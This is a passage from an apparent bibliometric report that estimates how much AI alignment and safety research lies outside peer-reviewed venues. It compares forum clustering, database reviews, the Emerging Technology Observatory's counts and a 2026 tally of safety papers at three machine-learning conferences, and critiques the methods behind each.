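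Foundations was the largest cluster, and its output was the most concentrated among a few authors. Its five most prolific authors had 444 works between them, up to 45% of the cluster (less if they wrote some of these together). In tool alignment, the top five had 75, or at most 13%. Much of the forum's lead in theory may therefore reflect a few people posting frequently. If those five had put their ideas into one long paper a year instead, foundations would have been a much smaller cluster, with a different split between venues.

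*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) used the five cluster labels to organise its overview of approaches to alignment. It cites the same work on adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to make it fail) as representative of both agent alignment and tool alignment, whereas the clustering has to assign such work to a single cluster.

### Whether topic explains the split

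K-means does not establish that there are five subfields, because the researchers choose the number of clusters. The total distance between texts and their cluster centers falls as clusters are added, until every text has its own, so minimizing that distance can't identify a useful number. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the distance for different numbers of clusters and looked for the point where adding more stopped helping much, a choice they acknowledged was partly subjective. K-means will also divide a continuous spread of texts into five clusters as readily as it will find five separate groups. On the team's map, forum posts and arXiv papers shaded into each other, so at least some of the boundaries probably divide texts that vary continuously.

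A different number of clusters could change the finding about venues. Splitting tool alignment in two might separate interpretability work, some of which is posted on forums, from robustness work, which is mostly in conference papers. Merging value alignment with agent alignment would combine a cluster that leans towards the forum with one that leans towards arXiv, and might remove most of the contrast between them.

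Writing style is a more serious difficulty. An abstract summarises a whole paper in formal prose, while the opening of a post may tell a story, thank people or explain why the author is writing. SPECTER was built for scientific papers, and it could easily place two texts on the same subject far apart because their styles differ. If so, the clusters would partly sort the texts by venue, and it would be unsurprising to find forum posts over-represented in some of them.

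The evidence is mixed on whether the clusters reflect subject or writing style. The team noted that texts from the two sources tended to occupy different regions of the map, and listed formatting as a remaining bias in its LessWrong summary. The common words in the clusters also differ in tone as well as in subject. Those in the agent cluster include "reward" and "policy", which are reinforcement learning terms, but also "propose" and "framework", which are typical of abstracts. Those in the theoretical clusters include "think", "want" and a truncated form of "don't".

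However, the classifier accepted forum posts after training on arXiv papers alone, so the embeddings must hold a good deal of information about subject that doesn't depend on style. The clusters also make sense to people who know the field. Levine and Abbeel, who work on reinforcement learning, were the top authors in the agent cluster, although SPECTER never saw authors' names. But authors also have favourite venues and personal styles, so we can't tell from a sensible list of names whether the clusters reflect subject, venue or style.

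The clusters also partly reflect when the texts were written. The map showed a drift over time, and the team found that the field began with the foundations cluster. A cluster could therefore look theoretical partly because it is old. Because the corpus had so few arXiv papers from after 2019, recent subjects would also look more forum-based than they were.

When the team added the 4,621 classifier papers and redrew the map, the original clusters still occupied distinct regions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team didn't rerun k-means on the enlarged corpus. When a reader asked whether the new papers would change the clusters, the reply was that they might. The new papers also filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment, which suggests that the original gap was partly due to missing papers.

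A better test would use research that appears both as an arXiv paper and as a forum post. If the two versions usually fell into the same cluster, the clusters would mostly reflect topic. People could also label a random sample by subject, with the formatting and venue removed. Until someone runs one of these tests, it is reasonable to hypothesize that theoretical work is more concentrated on the forum, given the nature of the venues, but the clusters are weak evidence for the size of the difference. Later counts by subarea start from papers at named conferences and have different problems.

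### 356 works too many

The cluster sizes in the paper add up to 3,201, but the team reported clustering only 2,845 Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. The clusters contain 356 more works than they should, about 11% of the 3,201.

Duplicates are one possible cause. In the comments under the LessWrong summary, a member of the team said their list of arXiv papers contained duplicates, which they removed when extracting the text. If the clustering used an earlier list, the extra entries could be repeated papers, but nobody has confirmed this. The download dates don't obviously explain the discrepancy, because Kirchner and colleagues analysed posts downloaded on 21 March 2022 and released a dataset from 4 June, which should have had more posts. Adding the 372 reports and papers from outside arXiv to the 2,845 gives 3,217, which is close to 3,201, but the paper describes only two sources in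 this part of the analysis.

Because of the discrepancy, the forum's share of the clustered works could be anywhere from 67%, if all 356 extra entries came from arXiv, to 78%, if they were all forum posts. The extra entries also loosen the limit on applied work given above, because arXiv could account for as much as 92% of the agent and tool clusters. The cluster sizes show roughly which subjects were large, but they aren't precise enough for exact calculations.

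### What the dataset contains now

The team released its data, and volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info, now maintain it. Their *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 14,271 entries. This is more than twice the 6,062 texts the 2022 paper treated as alignment research, but the sources have changed, so the difference doesn't measure growth in the field.

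The dataset still includes the Alignment Forum, relevant arXiv papers, wikis and blogs. Instead of all of LessWrong, which the 2022 version included as a baseline, it now has selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its blog list has dropped Qualia Computing and added OpenAI's research pages, DeepMind's technical blog and the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes work on how models function internally. The dataset also includes readings from an AI safety course, more video transcripts and a set of individually chosen documents.

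The dataset's description doesn't give the number of works from each source, so calculating the forums' share of works would require downloading the dataset. File sizes provide a crude substitute. In the listing for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the files for the three forums take up about 165 of 440 megabytes, or 38%, and the arXiv file takes up 117, or 27% (calculated from the listed sizes). These percentages roughly weight works by length, although the files also contain tags, bibliographies and other details. Any Alignment Forum post that also appears in the LessWrong file would be counted twice.

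The most useful fields for measuring peer review are the journal reference and the DOI (the permanent identifier publishers assign to articles), which arXiv entries can include. Both were already in the first release, according to its documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022). That release also recorded each arXiv paper's classifier score and whether someone had labelled it by hand. The current list of fields has neither, so users can no longer filter out doubtful papers by score.

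A filled-in journal reference on arXiv is a good sign that a paper was published somewhere, though the reader still has to check whether the venue used referees. An empty field is only weak evidence that a paper wasn't reviewed, because authors have to add the reference themselves and many never do so after a conference accepts their paper. Counting every paper with an empty field as unreviewed would therefore overstate the share of the literature outside peer-reviewed venues.

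## Academic databases and reviews restricted to peer-reviewed papers

Kirchner and colleagues started with a forum and then looked for papers. Reviewers in most academic fields instead start by searching a scholarly database, an index of articles from journals, conference proceedings and sometimes preprint servers, and then discard irrelevant results. These databases don't index LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so a corpus built this way contains no forum posts, and its papers are often about quite different subjects.

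Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, were early users of this approach. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial indexes that choose which journals and proceedings to cover, and Google Scholar, which also picks up preprints. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Conference papers made up 47.71% of what they found and journal articles 39.89%. The breakdown has no category for preprints, so it probably describes Scopus alone. (The six published percentages add up to 101%, so at least one is slightly wrong.)

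The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which are unusual subjects for the Alignment Forum. The interpretability query required only "interpretable" or "interpretability" along with "artificial intelligence", which plenty of ordinary applied machine learning papers would match. Juric and colleagues noted that their search missed a considerable amount of interesting research that appeared only in preprints, or in blogs and the comments under them.

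### From search terms to 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what published research covers to challenge the common view that AI safety is mainly a project to prevent existential catastrophe. They completed their search of titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023. A paper had to match at least one term in each row of this table, where an asterisk stands for any ending.

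| Part of the query | Terms |
|---|---|
| AI | AI, AGI, frontier AI, artificial intelligence, artificial general or super intelligence, machine learning, and supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised or reinforcement learning |
| Safety | safe\*, robust\*, align\* |
| Stage in a system's life | 18 terms, including design, model\*, system, data\*, train\*, operat\*, online and delet\* |

The last row can't have excluded much, because nearly every machine learning abstract mentions a model, data or training. "Robust" is a common word in the field too. The query as printed should match far more than the 2,666 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reported after removing duplicates, so they probably applied another limit that they didn't mention.

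The review added 117 papers by snowballing and screened everything twice, first by title and abstract and then by full text. It rejected papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application. This left 383 of the 2,783 candidates, or 14% by my calculation.

The motivation test resembles Riedel and Deibel's but is much easier to pass. They looked for work motivated by transformative AI, whereas a paper on classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data could pass this test by explaining that unreliable classifiers are unsafe.

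### How some preprints got in

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used snowballing to catch important work that had not been through peer review. They started from 11 influential papers. They cite at least three of these as arXiv preprints, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They acknowledged that this method was not comprehensive and could miss relevant preprints.

They describe the final corpus as "primarily" peer-reviewed, without saying how many of the 383 papers were unreviewed. If everything from the two databases had passed review, the published counts set an upper limit on the unreviewed share. That share would be 31% if all 117 snowballed papers survived the screening and none had passed review. If they survived at the same 14% rate as the other candidates, only about 16 would remain, and the share would be 4% at most. The real figure could easily lie between the two, because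 papers found through influential safety research are more likely than average to be relevant and so survive screening, but some will have appeared at conferences.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an essay about the review, calls all 383 papers peer-reviewed. A reader who relied on the essay would put the share of papers outside peer-reviewed venues at zero.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for discussing AI safety within certain communities. They add that a truly comprehensive analysis would include both. Because their corpus excludes these forums by design, it can't be used to estimate how much alignment research appears there.

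### What the 383 papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk they address. From most to least common, the eight types are:

1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes work on explaining a model's decisions
3. system misspecification, such as getting the requirements wrong
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
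5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, where conditions change after training
8. undesirable behaviour

The last type includes corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), self-modifying systems, and arguments about superintelligence. It is the smallest type here, though it would probably include much of the foundations cluster, the largest cluster in the 2022 corpus.

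They also mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, with terms about trust and accountability. The others cover safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks and defences. Kirchner and colleagues clustered whole texts rather than terms. The map includes only terms that occur at least 10 times, so it could easily leave out the specialised vocabulary of a small subfield.

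Kasirzadeh reported that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce risks. The search terms must have contributed to this, since "robust\*" brings in research on noisy data, the largest group. A paper on superintelligence and human extinction would match only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".

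The review shows that there is a good deal of peer-reviewed safety research on ordinary engineering problems, whatever the forums contain. But the small fraction of work on extinction applies only to the papers it covers, and including the forums could raise that fraction considerably.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's 56,000 articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has a much larger count. Its Research Almanac lists 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation, and gives this as 21% of the total. This implies a total of about 56,000 articles, or anywhere from about 55,000 to 57,700 because the 21% is rounded.

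The figures for the most-cited tenth of articles provide a check on the total. The Almanac lists 1,643 of these articles with US authors (30%) and 916 with Chinese authors (16%), which implies about 5,560 highly cited articles and therefore about 55,600 articles in total.

The Emerging Technology Observatory calls its definition of AI safety "broad by design". It covers research on making AI systems do their intended job under real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and alignment with human values. Research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean don't count. An article is also less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for future research. The Alignment Forum has a lot of writing of that kind, so this definition would probably exclude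 many posts even if the database contained them.

A classifier applies the definition. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its corpus, staff labelled 2,806 articles by reading titles and abstracts. Other researchers using the same written definition independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, used them to label articles automatically, and trained a logistic regression model on the results.

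In a test on held-out articles, 73.1% of those the classifier accepted belonged (its precision), and it accepted 79.8% of those that belonged (its recall). If those rates held everywhere, about 41,000 of the 56,000 articles it accepted would belong, and it would have missed another 10,000. The errors would largely cancel, leaving a true total of about 51,000.

The true total is probably lower than that. Staff had picked many of the labelled articles because they might concern safety, whereas the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. As with the 2022 classifier, false positives make up a larger share of the flagged papers when relevant papers are rare.

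### Preprints in the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses "article" for preprints and working papers as well as peer-reviewed publications, and arXiv is one of its sources. So its corpus includes unreviewed papers, though essentially no forum posts. The published figures don't show the share of the corpus that falls outside peer-reviewed venues.

The underlying records don't easily show it either. When the data include both a preprint and its published version, software merges them into one article, which avoids double counting. But the merged record keeps only the venue whose name comes last alphabetically. A paper listed under both arXiv and Neural Information Processing Systems would keep the conference's name, while one listed under arXiv and an AAAI conference would normally keep arXiv's and look like an unreviewed preprint. About a quarter of the articles in the full corpus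 have no venue.

The merged record also keeps the earliest year, so a preprint doesn't move to a later year when a journal publishes it, as preprints did in Riedel and Deibel's bibliography. This makes years easier to compare within an edition of the count, but different editions are not comparable. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* gave about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, 40% of them with American authors. The next edition gave about 45,000 for 2018–2023, 30% of them with American authors. That is about 12,000 and 13,500 American articles, and the current figure is 11,829.

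The latest number likely fell because the data changed. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the removal of Web of Science, which shrank the corpus by about 7%, and new affiliation data, which lowered some counts. Otherwise the number should have risen, because the six-year window replaced 2018 with 2024, and annual American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

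### How the research clusters work

The same corpus is used for a map of all science, with nearly 92,000 research clusters. The clustering was at first based only on citations. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the clusters, since December 2025 the method has also used the similarity of titles and abstracts, measured with embeddings.

The software treats articles as points in a network and links them by citation and similarity. It then runs the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a grouping with high modularity, meaning many links inside groups compared with links between them. The standard formula for modularity is

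$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of links in the network, $L_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends at articles in that group. The squared term is roughly the proportion of links that would fall inside the group by chance.

For example, suppose six articles form two sets of three. Each article is linked to the other two in its set, and one extra link joins the sets, for seven links in total. Treating the sets as separate groups gives $Q = 2(3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$, while putting all six articles in one group gives 0, so the algorithm would keep the sets separate.

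The algorithm is partly random, so the team ran it five times and kept only links between articles that were grouped together in at least three runs. Only established articles shape the clusters: those that are more than four years old and cite at least 10 others, or that are more than 1,000 days old and have both cited and been cited at least once. The software breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the cluster it has the strongest links to. It then adds the newer and less connected articles in the same way.

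These rules work against a young field that publishes much of its research on forums. A new alignment preprint can't count toward forming a cluster for nearly three years. A theoretical subfield with 40 indexed papers and 400 posts would have no cluster of its own, because the posts aren't in the network and 40 papers are too few. In 2024, using the older method, the Emerging Technology Observatory listed prominent safety clusters with themes that included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning.

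In July 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory released a public version of the clusters that lists the main sources of articles in each one. It could show which safety topics rely most on arXiv, although the rule for choosing a venue would make the results less clear.

### What a broad definition does to the forum's share

The forum's share shrinks as a definition admits more academic work. The next table shows the size of this effect by adding the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts from the 2022 corpus to four collections of papers. It includes a narrower count from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. *Whose Safety?* limited safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put ethics and general reliability in separate classes.

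| Papers set beside the 2,138 posts | Number of papers | Posts as a share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review | 383 | 85% |
| Kirchner and colleagues' hand-picked arXiv papers | 707 | 75% |
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | 2,182 | 49% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory's count | about 56,000 | 4% |

(The percentages are calculations. The collections cover different years, so none of these is an estimate of the forum's real share.)

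The rows differ in more than their definitions of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also define safety broadly, and their corpus is small because they rejected most of the candidates. But much of the difference between 49% and 4% must come from the robustness, explainability and bias research that the Observatory's definition includes but Silva and Oduro put in other classes.

Other studies define the field more loosely or more tightly. In its first stage, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labelled a paper on language models or generative AI "AI safety & reliability" if its title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "evaluation", "testing" and "control". Nearly all machine learning papers would meet that keyword criterion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed only work on value alignment and included 85 papers.

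*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition, on the grounds that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the field's traditional core topics and that any line between them is arbitrary. That may well be right about safety, but a corpus made up mostly of papers on other kinds of safety can't show where alignment research appears. A forum share of 4% in such a corpus would mainly measure how much those other fields publish.

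### Whether to restrict a review to refereed papers

Reviewers usually restrict a review to peer-reviewed papers for the sake of quality. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of Web of Science by describing the database's contents as high-quality, peer-reviewed and reliably indexed. A reviewer with thousands of candidate papers can't check every proof and experiment, but peer review means that someone else has at least looked at each paper. Including forum posts would require another test of quality, such as votes or the reviewer's own judgment, which would be harder to defend.

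Another advantage is that other people can repeat a database search. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, had to use documents that scholarly databases don't index, and acknowledged that this made its search less replicable and more open to bias. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) deliberately included news reports, social media posts and newsletters among the 333 sources in its review of safe AI adoption. It allotted 20 days to the search, and another team would probably find a different set of sources in the same time.

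Database searches are less repeatable than they look, though. Rerunning the query printed in *AI Safety for Everyone* would probably return far more than 2,666 papers. One of its terms is also misspelled as "decomission\*", which wouldn't match "decommission".

The main objection to this restriction is that it can exclude important work. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) excluded unrefereed literature to keep quality high, but acknowledges that it could have missed crucial contributions. It offers some reassurance by noting that little such literature turned up when following citations. This would be weak reassurance for alignment, because academic authors may read forum posts without citing them, in which case following citations from refereed papers would seldom lead to the forums.

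Academic databases can also miss company research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that work by OpenAI and Anthropic was sometimes sparse in OpenAlex, a large open index, and collected the missing publications from the companies' websites.

How much these omissions matter depends on the review's purpose. Refereed papers are a sensible corpus for finding out which safety methods have had some outside check, but they can't be used to measure how much of the field lacks that check, because the search excludes unreviewed work.

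The Emerging Technology Observatory's broader corpus is more useful for this purpose because it includes preprints. The full corpus isn't public, but the Observatory publishes its AI safety labels as an add-on to OpenAlex. A researcher could draw 400 labelled articles at random, remove the false positives, and check whether each remaining article had passed peer review. If about 290 remained, the researcher could estimate the share of the indexed literature that lies outside peer-reviewed venues to within about six percentage points. Forum posts would still need a separate count.

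## Safety papers accepted at three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026

The Observatory's records often don't show whether an article passed peer review. Conference proceedings avoid that problem because referees have assessed every paper in them. In 2026 a team counted the safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), and published the results in a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed venue. Because the study covers only reviewed papers, it can't show what share of the literature lies outside peer review, but it gives the number of reviewed papers by year and subarea, which is needed to estimate that share.

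### How the team classified the papers

The corpus has 55,794 papers: everything accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems (the most capable ones) and on misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend)
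- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Each safety paper also got one of 17 subdomains and a score on a seven-point rubric for how central safety was to it. The team published its prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check individual decisions, but it gave no overall error rate.

A similar study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), did test its classifier. It looked for safety and ethics papers among 102,329 from 12 venues, dated 2020 to 2025, by searching for keywords and then having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the matches. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, so the model applied the definition about as consistently as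 a person would. (The paper reports the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be uncorrected.) This is mildly reassuring about the 2026 study, although that study used a different model and definition.

### The rise since 2019

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
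|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| Total | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The share of accepted papers that were about safety grew about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but there were only nine such papers in 2019. The increase from 2020 was 12-fold, calculated from the published counts. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024 and was similar at all three conferences.

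Classification errors can't explain much of the rise unless they became more frequent. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were false positives, the model wrongly labeled only one paper in 300 as safety research that year. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it identified as safety research in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may well have increased, though, because more researchers now give safety as a reason for their work. *You should go to ML conferences*, a post addressed to alignment researchers, describes safety concerns as part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. A model given only abstracts could mistake some of those papers for safety research.

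The early counts may also be too low. Riedel and Deibel recorded 92 technical safety works in traditional formats for 2019, compared with nine here. Their list included journals, other conferences and unreviewed manuscripts, so these three conferences would not have published all 92. But the conferences already had many papers on robustness in 2019, and the model probably classed most of them as reliability or general capabilities. Attacks on image classifiers and chatbots raise similar problems, but only the chatbot is clearly a frontier system. Part of the growth may therefore reflect researchers switching to language models. Looking up Riedel and Deibel's conference papers in the study's public data would show how the model classified them.

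The row for 2026 is incomplete. The series ends with ICML 2026 because the team published before that year's NeurIPS, scheduled for 6–12 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Some NeurIPS acceptances are already public. For example, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) lists 94 main-conference papers by its researchers.

Comparing 999 with the previous year's 744 therefore understates the growth. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 accepted papers in the main track, which leaves 6,959 of the 2025 total for ICLR and ICML. If safety made up the same 6.1% at each conference, ICLR and ICML had about 420 safety papers in 2025, and that number more than doubled in a year. Much of the increase came from the conferences accepting more papers overall. ICLR alone accepted 5,356 in 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, an article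 on a Taiwanese financial news site. If NeurIPS 2026 accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them concern safety, it will add roughly 440 to the 999.

### What the papers are about

The descriptions below give each term's usual meaning, and the team's rubric may draw some lines differently.

| Subdomain | Papers | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Explaining a model's behaviour from its inner workings |
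| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Withstanding inputs designed to cause failure |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other barriers against harmful use |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing for abilities that could cause serious harm |
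| Monitoring | 53 | Watching a system for signs of trouble while it runs |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Systems that mislead people or hide their aims |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm a system could do even if it tried |
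| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predicting AI development and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models deliberately given a flaw for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | Biological dangers, such as help with making pathogens |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally |

The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers and the eight smallest contain 5% (both calculated). Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Agent foundations has 27 papers, although foundations was the largest cluster in the 2022 corpus.

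Some of the smallest counts may partly reflect the labelling, because each paper has only one subdomain. A paper that studies a model trained to deceive people could count as either model organisms or scheming and deception, and a paper on control could be labelled as monitoring. With only five or nine papers in a category, a few such choices make a large difference.

The study may also miss peer-reviewed papers in other parts of the same conferences. The team describes its corpus as main-conference papers, and NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* lists separate calls for position papers and for evaluations and datasets. If the corpus leaves those tracks out, the study would most undercount papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and policy.

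Interpretability, the largest subdomain, may instead be overcounted. It belongs to the safety class, while explainable AI belongs with truthfulness and reliability, and researchers don't use the two terms consistently. Roytburg and Miller put both "interpretability" and "explainability" on their list of safety keywords, and plain "transparency" on their ethics list. Removing every interpretability paper would leave 1,671 safety papers and lower the safety share for all years from 4.2% to 3.0%. That would exclude too much, but it gives an upper limit on the overcount from this boundary. No outside standard settles where the line belongs. The Emerging Technology Observatory had to write its own definition partly because the leading research repositories have no category for AI safety.

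### Why a low count isn't an outside share

A subarea with $R$ reviewed works and $U$ unreviewed ones has an outside share of $U/(U+R)$. The study supplies only part of $R$ and none of $U$, so the table can't show which subjects researchers mostly publish elsewhere. For example, if the five accepted papers on model organisms were the only reviewed works on the subject, the outside share would be 90% with 45 unreviewed works, 50% with five, and zero with none. Interpretability could have a higher outside share despite its 657 accepted papers, since on the same assumption 1,971 unreviewed works would put it at 75%.

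The main proceedings of three leading conferences contain hardly any papers on control or AI welfare, or at least the model identified hardly any. Someone who learned about alignment only from those proceedings would see very little about either subject.

Conference studies deliberately leave out preprints. Roytburg and Miller gave three reasons: preprints haven't passed peer review and may not represent a field's participants well; many would be counted again when a conference accepted them; and the only feasible way to find them all would be to follow links between works, which would distort a study of those links. These are good reasons for a study of how much safety and ethics researchers collaborate, but the resulting data lacks the preprints and posts needed to measure how much of the literature lies outside peer-reviewed venues.

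### Who wrote the papers

The team compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched each safety paper's opening page and acknowledgments for them. A language model then decided whether each match showed an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a mere mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (The team couldn't retrieve the text of the other 45 papers, all from ICML, because their titles had changed between submission and the final version.)

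Nine papers are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the 95% confidence interval for five out of nine runs from about 27% to 81%. The full dataset allows a steadier comparison. About 600 papers had links over the whole period, 150 of them from 2026. That leaves about 450 of the 1,329 papers from earlier years, or 34%, assuming that the team counted links the same way throughout. The team estimated that it had missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this and assuming that all 45 unretrieved papers had links would raise the 2026 figure to only about 21%.

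Researchers with no recorded link to the listed organisations accounted for about 85% of the increase in safety papers. Their papers rose from 4 to 804, while linked papers rose from 5 to 150. Linked papers also grew as a share of everything accepted, from 0.2% to at least 1.3%, but safety papers without a link grew much faster.

Among the linked papers, the ranking of organisations depends on how contributions are credited. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Quebec institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The team acknowledged being lax in naming non-corporate organisations as leaders, which raised Mila's position. If any author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, received credit in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder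 in only 10.

It is less clear who the unlinked researchers are. Many probably work at universities, since the Emerging Technology Observatory found that Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Google produced the most safety articles, under its much broader definition. Roytburg and Miller's data also suggest that many contributors don't specialise in the subject. Of their 20,690 authors, 78% had only one safety or ethics paper in the corpus (calculated). Some of these will be students early in their careers or people who usually write on forums, but a good number must be machine learning researchers who otherwise work on something else.

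### How the outside share could fall with no change in habits

This growth matters because newcomers may publish differently from the existing safety community. Let $p$ be the fraction of all works on the subject that come from that community, $s_c$ the outside share of its works, and $s_o$ the outside share of everybody else's. The outside share of the whole subject is

$$S=p\,s_c+(1-p)\,s_o$$

If $s_o$ is lower than $s_c$, then $S$ falls whenever $p$ falls, even if $s_c$ and $s_o$ stay fixed. Here is an example with invented numbers.

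| | Safety community | Everyone else | Whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year: works | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Earlier year: outside peer review | 160 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 180 (72%) |
| Later year: works | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Later year: outside peer review | 320 (80%) | 640 (40%) | 960 (48%) |

The community has doubled its output and still publishes 80% of it without peer review, but the share of all works outside peer-reviewed venues has fallen from 72% to 48%. This overall share can fall even if both groups move away from peer review. If 85% of the community's works and 45% of the other group's were outside these venues in the later year, the total would be 1,060 of 2,000 works, or 53%, which is still below 72%.

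Whether this has happened depends mostly on $s_o$, which nobody has measured. University researchers in machine learning need conference papers for their careers and seldom write forum posts, so their outside share is probably lower. It won't be close to zero, because the conferences reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track in 2025. If every submission had an independent one-in-four chance and authors gave up after three tries, 42% of papers would never be accepted. In practice, authors revise their papers between attempts and can try less selective venues, which should lower that figure, but some give up after one rejection.

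*You should go to ML conferences* gives a personal guess that conferences have perhaps two or three times as much "prosaic" safety work (work on systems of the kind that already exist) as a person would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. If that is right and the two sets don't overlap, between a quarter and a third of such work would be in those channels. The guess leaves out theory, where the proportion could be very different.

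The share of technical safety research outside peer-reviewed venues has probably fallen since 2019. But anyone who measured such a fall would have to calculate it separately for the safety community and for everyone else before concluding that forum writers had started submitting to conferences.

### Other venues and preprints

The three conferences hold only part of the reviewed literature. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 safety and ethics papers, of which 2,046 (32%) were at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Another 2,156 were in the ACL Anthology, which collects language processing papers, and the rest were at AAAI, a general AI conference, and three meetings on ethics or trustworthy AI. The 32% is somewhat low because their data ended before the 2025 ICML and NeurIPS proceedings appeared, and many of the papers elsewhere concern ethics. Still, the 2,328 safety papers must fall well short of all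 the reviewed work, so using them as $R$ in the formula would make the outside share too high. For example, if there were 2,328 unreviewed works, the formula would give a share of 50%, but the share would be 25% if the true number of reviewed papers were three times as large.

The study also leaves out workshops. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its 2026 meeting. A new subject such as control may well appear in workshop papers some years before a noticeable number of papers on it appear in the main proceedings.

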